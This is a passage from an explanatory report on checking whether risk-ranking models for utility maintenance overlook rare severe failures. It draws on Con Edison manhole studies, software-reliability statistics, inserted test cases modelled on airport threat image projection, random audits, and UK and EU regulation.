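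The policy's regret is its long-run average cost minus that of an imaginary "Oracle" that knows every part's true wear behaviour. This regret provably shrinks to zero as parts last longer relative to the time between decisions, with replacement and failure costs growing in proportion.

In simulations with wear in whole steps, the policy's average regret was 11.1% of the Oracle's cost when parts failed at a wear level of 10, and 3.1% when they failed at 30. On laboratory data from 52 X-ray tube filaments, the policy cost 0.63% less on average than the best existing method and was much faster to compute. With only five filaments to learn from, it cost 0.35% more.

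This is a strong result for parts like X-ray filaments, but it doesn't guarantee much about rare catastrophes. A failure in these tests cost five or ten times as much as a planned replacement, while the vessel's failure would cost 500 times as much as its repair. The proof keeps that ratio fixed as costs grow, so it doesn't cover failures that become ever more expensive relative to prevention. In the simulations, average regret rose from 5.0% to 8.2% when the cost of a failure went from five to ten times that of a replacement. The policy also needs wear that sensors can measure. It assumes that a replacement is always possible when the policy calls for one, so there is no backlog, and the guarantee doesn't cover which of two overdue jobs should go first.

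### Matching the remedy to the error

An operator has to know why a job ranks low before choosing a remedy.

| Remedy | Wrong estimate | Wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence weighting | No, and it can make estimates less stable | Yes, if the weights reflect the real harm |
| Separate models with priors | Yes | Partly, because each failure mode can have its own cost |
| Precursors and near misses | Yes, if the precursor leads to the severe failure | No |
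| CVaR | No | Yes, if the average hides losses the operator can't accept |
| Extreme-value curves | Yes, for the size of losses | No |
| Constraints and separate queues | Only if consequence alone decides what is critical | Yes |
| Priority that rises with waiting | Only if the wait leads to an inspection | No, but it limits how long the job waits |

The thinning vessel's estimated failure probability is 100 times too low, so consequence weighting and CVaR would mostly produce a new score with the same error. A wall-thickness reading or a physical prior would correct the estimate.

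## How to check a ranking before and during use

An operator has to find out that a ranking is wrong before choosing a remedy. Using the ranking and counting the severe failures that follow takes far too long when such failures are rare. Checks that look for dangerous defects or use known severe cases are feasible because such defects and cases are easier to collect than new failures.

### How long direct testing would take

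Suppose an operator wants to show that the vessels low on its list fail less than once in 100,000 vessel-years. By the rule of three, this takes 300,000 vessel-years without a failure, or 30 years for a fleet of 10,000. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 vessel-years. Even vessels ten times safer than required would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in the original 300,000. The ranking would also change long before the test ended. PG&E, for example, replaced its model three times in about five years.

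Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed only a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for the first failure.

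Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the test enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. An operator who corrects a ranking after each incident faces a similar difficulty, because the errors that cause frequent incidents are found first.

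Building several versions of a ranking helps less than expected because they can miss the same severe items. If two rankings each miss 10% of severe items and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if neither model has wall-thickness readings, both could miss the same 10%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that some inputs are hard for every version.

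Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record can show. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance of a further period t without a failure, after a period t₀ without one, is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 4,000 transformer-years without a fire, there is therefore only a 50% chance of another 4,000 without one. Prior knowledge can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must essentially believe that figure before the test starts.

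A supplier's good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a method that has worked in all of n projects has an (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of working in the next, again assuming no prior knowledge. For a ranking method that has succeeded at ten plants, the chance is 11 ÷ 12, or about 92%. That figure holds only if the new plant resembles the other ten and somebody could tell whether the method had succeeded.

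These limits apply more strictly to the ranking software than to the equipment. Engineers can test a vessel above its normal pressure and infer that it has a margin at normal pressure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, so good results on hard cases don't guarantee good results on easier ones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but its guidance states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

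### Testing on later years and withheld failure modes

A basic test is to train the model on records up to a cut-off date, freeze the ranking, and see where the assets that failed in later years had ranked. The model must receive only data that was available on that date. When researchers at Columbia University built rankings for Con Edison, New York City's electricity company, some of their models made perfect predictions because errors in recorded times made the consequences of an outage appear to come before it.

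The researchers also had to leave out data on neutral cables, which serve as a ground. Crews often add these after a serious event in a manhole, and the database showed only the current cables. A high share of neutral cables was therefore a sign of a past event, and a model that used it would have seemed to predict better than it did.

Testing on later years doesn't show how a model handles a failure mode that is missing from its records. To estimate that, an operator can withhold a known one:

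1. Choose a failure mode with at least 20 recorded failures, and delete those failures and the repairs they led to from the training data.
2. Retrain the model, and rank all the assets as they stood before the deleted failures.
3. Count how many of the assets that failed in this way rank high enough for crews to reach.
4. Repeat the test for other failure modes.

Suppose crews can inspect the top 10% of the list, and the failure mode withheld from training has 20 failures. A random order would put two of them in the top 10% on average, and five or more only about 4% of the time. If the model puts 12 there, some of its inputs, such as age or load, also predict a type of failure it wasn't trained on. If it puts only two there, the ranking is no better than a random order at catching that failure mode, and the operator needs to choose inspections by consequence instead.

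A poor result is more informative than a good one, because only fairly common failure modes have enough records for the test, and these may be more like each other than like a sudden brittle crack.

### Con Edison's manholes

The most useful score is recall at capacity for severe items alone, which is the share of all severe items that crews would reach. For example, fires and explosions in Con Edison's manholes are rare but dangerous. *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (Rudin et al., 2010) ranked the borough's manholes and service boxes by their vulnerability to such events, and Con Edison used the results to help prioritise repairs.

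Much of the work went into deciding which past events were serious. Con Edison's records were typed trouble tickets, in which staff had written "service box" in at least 38 ways. Each ticket had a code for the type of trouble, but a study showed the code didn't match experts' judgement of how serious an event was. So the researchers used the text of the ticket, including its length and whether it mentioned smoke or replacement cable. They first tried to predict events over about 60 days, then switched to a year because the insulation can take months or years to break down.

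The team later ran a blind test in the Bronx. The model had full data up to 2007, partial data for 2008 and none for 2009. The team then checked where it had ranked the manholes that had serious events in 2009.

| Part of the list | Manholes | Manholes with a serious event | Expected in a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2,721 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Next 10% | 2,721 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Remaining 80% | 21,770 | 8 | 14.4 |

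If crews could inspect 10% of the manholes, recall at capacity would be 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. A random order would do this well only about once in 6,000 tries, so the ranking contains useful information. But crews who inspected only the top tenth would have missed ten of the 18 manholes. With so few events, the true recall could be from about 22% to 69%.

The same collaboration had more precise results for feeders, the high-voltage cables that supply the city's neighbourhoods. By 2008, over 60% of feeder failures occurred among the 15% that the model ranked most vulnerable, and fewer than 1% among the 25% it ranked safest. The share of failures in the safest part of the list is a good measure of deferral that other operators could use. However, feeders fail often, so these figures don't show how well a model finds the manholes that will catch fire. If a company combined both kinds of failure in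 one score, the score would mostly reflect feeder failures.

An operator can also record the rank of every item that has a serious event. *Reactive point processes* (2015) did this for Con Edison's manholes, updating the ranking for each day of 2010. Whenever a serious event occurred, the researchers counted how many of about 53,000 manholes the model had scored as more vulnerable. Individual ranks are useful when events are few, because ranking an item just below the cut-off is a much smaller error than ranking it last.

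Recall can fall when repairs guided by a ranking prevent events that would have counted as hits. If crews repair the top tenth of the Bronx list and prevent six of the eight events there, the next test would find two events in the top tenth and ten below it. Recall would drop from 44% to 17%, although the ranking is as good as before. To correct for this, the operator has to count the urgent defects that crews found during repairs as well as the events that still happened.

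### Inserting severe cases

If there are too few real severe cases to test a ranking, engineers can construct some. They take the record of a sound asset, change only the fields that a particular defect would change, add it to a copy of the live data and see where it ranks. They then measure the share of these cases that rank high enough for crews to get to them. If 30 independent cases all rank that high, the true share that would be missed is probably below about 10%. If 300 do, it is probably below about 1%. These figures apply only to defects like the ones the engineers thought of.

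Engineers can also test a ranking by inserting records from before real accidents. At North Hyde, such a test could have shown that SGT3's end-of-life score did not account for the damp bushing.

An operator should repeat the test every time the model changes. From July 2008, Con Edison's system rebuilt its feeder model every four hours, too often for anyone to review each version. Software could run a fixed set of severe cases through every new version and keep the old version in use if any case fell below the cut-off. The set needs new cases occasionally, or developers may tune the model to pass it.

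Airports have used inserted cases for years. In threat image projection, software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to 1–4% of the baggage images that security officers examine. When an officer presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the image was a test. If it was, the officer checks the bag again without the added image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 officers over four years at a European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences in skill. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, if the images were hard enough that officers missed more than 10% of them. By the standard formula for longer tests, it would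 take about 390 images to reach 0.9, the level the researchers recommend aiming for when a score affects someone's job.

The scores also predicted how well officers did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is the strongest evidence that inserted cases can measure performance on real ones. An earlier study found only a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

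The reliability result is less relevant to a ranking model, which normally gives the same record the same score every time, so an operator needs varied cases more than repeated ones. But planners also review the maintenance lists, and people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. Adding a few severe cases to those lists could keep planners alert, provided someone removes the cases before a crew sets out or the model trains on them.

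Inserted cases can be too easy to spot if they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 officers on 600 images. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Officers found these badly aligned threats more easily. The researchers estimate that without them, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

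That is a small effect, but it could be larger for a maintenance model. A constructed record may have every field filled in when real ones are half empty, and software can detect this pattern more consistently than a person can. Before using the cases, the operator could ask experienced planners to try to pick them out from a mix of constructed and real records. If the planners can, the cases need more work.

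### Random inspections at the bottom of the list

Every check so far depends on recorded failures or imagined defects. Only an inspection can show what is wrong with low-ranked equipment now. The operator inspects a random sample of the items ranked too low for crews to reach and counts the urgent defects.

If a share p of these items has an urgent defect, the chance of finding at least one in n inspections is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 95% gives the sample size:

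| Share of low-ranked items with an urgent defect | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

About 300 inspections are therefore enough to reveal a defect that affects 1% of the items. If they find nothing, the operator can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the items have the defect, but a list of 10,000 items could still contain up to 100 urgent defects. In the earlier fleet of 10,000 vessels, ten had thinning walls, and 300 random inspections would have only a 26% chance of finding any of them.

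An operator can make better use of inspections by concentrating them where a failure would do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 vessels stand near houses, and one of those has a thinning wall. The operator has a 3% chance of finding that vessel by spreading 300 inspections over the whole fleet, and a 30% chance by doing all 300 near houses. The operator should still choose vessels at random within that group, because inspectors who pick the ones that look suspicious will repeat whatever assumptions shaped the ranking.

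The inspection must also be able to detect the defect. The extra surveys of SGT3, for example, could not have found a damp bushing. If an inspection finds only half of the defects present, the operator needs about twice as many inspections.

Random inspections can also supply the labels a model never gets when crews skip low-ranked items. In the earlier example, crews inspected 100 welds a year on an older pipeline and none on a newer one, where 10% of the welds had cracks. Moving ten inspections to random welds on the newer line would give a 65% chance of finding a crack there in the first year, and about 90% by the end of the second. It would also find more cracks overall, because the rate on the older line was 6%.

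Few operators seem to publish audits of this kind. The safety monitor's check of old PG&E repair tags came close, but it didn't use a random sample. At National Grid, Cliteur and colleagues inspected every asset covered by their audit, regardless of its records. They found some visible corrosion, including on auxiliary equipment, that had no work order, so a check that started from the list of work orders would have missed it.

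### Who pays for the inspections

If each inspection costs £400 and takes four hours of crew time, 300 inspections cost £120,000 and take 1,200 hours, or about two-thirds of a year's work for one person. In the fleet with ten thinning vessels, the inspections would find 0.3 of them on average. Repairs would cost another £120,000 on average and, if each lasts ten years, would remove about £600,000 of expected loss over that period.

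The inspections are therefore worthwhile in this example, but a manager may disagree, because there is about a 74% chance that they find nothing while crews put off 1,200 hours of work on visible faults. If inspections keep finding nothing over several years, the operator can reduce the sample, but shouldn't stop completely, because equipment deteriorates.

An operator also has less reason to pay for inspections when others would bear most of the loss. Airlines, for example, bore much of the cost of the North Hyde fire, so a company that counted only its own transformer and lost income would inspect too little. A regulator can correct this by requiring the inspections or by letting the company recover their cost from customers. Customers then pay for the inspections, but they also bear much of the risk.

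An operator can also commission its own audit, as National Grid did, if the regulator or the auditor draws the sample. If the operator chooses which items to inspect, it can unintentionally steer the auditor away from the worst ones.

Some inspections need an outage, which can limit them more than money does. For such equipment, it makes sense to add the random inspection to an outage planners have already booked, even though this makes the sample less random.

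### Monitoring the deferrals

When work is deferred without anyone deciding to defer it, there is no record of a decision, so the operator has to create one. Four measures would cover most such cases. The triggers below are examples.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest open safety job | Today's date minus the date someone first recorded the defect | 12 months |
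| Times passed over | Number of schedules issued without the job since it joined the list | 6 monthly schedules |
| Postponements without sign-off | Safety jobs past their due date that no named person has agreed to delay | Any |
| Warnings without a job | Readings in the most serious category that have no work order | Any |

The first measure uses the oldest job because an average would hide it. If 1,000 jobs have waited two months on average, adding one that has waited six years raises the average by only about two days. A job's age has to be counted from the date of the first warning. Otherwise staff can reset it by closing the job and opening a new one, or by lengthening the maintenance interval, as National Grid did for SGT3.

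The number of times a job has been passed over is the most direct measure of how a ranking affects it. But a job that narrowly missed six monthly schedules has the same count as one that ranked near the bottom each time, so the reviewer also needs to see the ranks. If a job's rank keeps getting worse while its score stays the same, new work is ranking above it.

Sign-off works only if the person signing has time to consider each postponement. A manager who approves 200 a month will soon approve them automatically. PG&E's yearly reassessments of the badly installed clamp did not prevent the fire. The person signing should record what evidence they looked at and what would change their decision.

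The last measure is to search for category 1 readings without a matching work order, which needs no model. This search is for jobs that were never on the list, and it would have revealed the missing job at North Hyde, replacing the damp bushing.

Cliteur and colleagues couldn't tell from the data they had how long replanned jobs at National Grid had waited. They suggested that the company's performance dashboard should explicitly track condition-based work, oil samples and jobs marked "Not Done". They also found that crews had completed only 77.4% of routine maintenance and inspections on time, far below the rate for basic, intermediate and major maintenance alone.

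Bingham requested indicators for deferred work, and National Grid promised to have them in place by 30 April 2026. It also promised to coordinate with NESO when a lack of outages causes the delay, and agreed to compare its maintenance targets with those of the rest of the industry by the end of the year. Its new asset management system is due to include target dates for defect repairs.

### What regulators require

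British regulators mostly hold operators responsible for the condition of their equipment and let them decide how to rank the work. For example, Ofgem's *Decision of the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority to close its investigation* (2026), on the Harker substation, concerned National Grid's general duties under the Electricity Act and its licence. Concrete there had broken away and exposed the steel inside. According to Power Technology, the company accepted that it had failed to inspect some structures thoroughly, assess their risks, or plan and resource the repairs. An operator could hardly defend itself in such a case by saying that a model had ranked the repairs low. But this kind of enforcement can be slow. Ofgem opened the case in March 2022 and closed it four years later.

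Ofgem also supervises the formulas that networks use to score risk. Audits of these methods in electricity transmission, gas transmission and gas distribution identified three categories of necessary changes, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Network Asset Risk Metric methodologies audit*. Ofgem consulted on the changes in February 2026 and published its *Decision on Modifications to the RIIO‑2 Network Asset Risk Metric (NARM) Methodologies* (2026) that June. Such audits can correct a formula, but auditors would have to look at the items themselves to find out whether a sound formula still ranks dangerous ones at the bottom.

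The British government answered NESO's North Hyde review in November 2025. In DESNZ's *NESO’s North Hyde report* (2025), the energy department took up NESO's recommendations that companies should regularly review outstanding problems, check that their precautions for overdue maintenance can detect likely failures, and assess the combined risks at each site. It turned those on asset management into four actions:

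| Action | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Review how companies manage extra-high-voltage substations | Energy Resilience Group, a partnership of government, regulators and industry | Autumn 2026 |
| Consider whether critical network assets need independent audits and inspections | Ofgem | Spring 2026 |
| Review the connections of strategically critical customers | Energy Resilience Group | Spring 2026 |
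| Consider extra resilience for those connections, case by case | Ofgem, the energy department and the Energy Resilience Group | Spring 2026 |

These actions are reviews, so they don't yet require the companies to do anything new, and none deals specifically with learned rankings. The most relevant part is a plan to agree on a way of prioritising asset management that accounts for risk to the whole energy system and to society. If the companies adopt it, their rankings could give more weight to a substation that supplies an airport. That would help correct a wrong objective, but not a wrong estimate of how likely the substation is to fail.

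Fixed legal dates seem to help, although the evidence is mixed. Cliteur and colleagues found that National Grid completed 96.3% of its legally required pressure equipment inspections on time, a much higher share than for bushing samples. But bushing sampling requires outages, and basic, intermediate and major maintenance were on time even more often than the legally required inspections, so the law may not be the main reason for the difference.

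Aviation security has gone further than energy in requiring tests with inserted cases. According to Buser and colleagues, EU rules require extra training for officers whose detection of projected threats falls below a set level. An energy regulator could write a similar rule for rankings, for example by requiring operators to stop using a model that ranks too many inserted severe cases too low to be acted on.

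The EU's AI Act may eventually apply to some maintenance models. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A model that only ranks valves for inspection may not qualify, because the Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as those that monitor water pressure.

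These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy for a maintenance ranking, so even once the duties apply, a provider could probably report an average score without the recall for severe failures.
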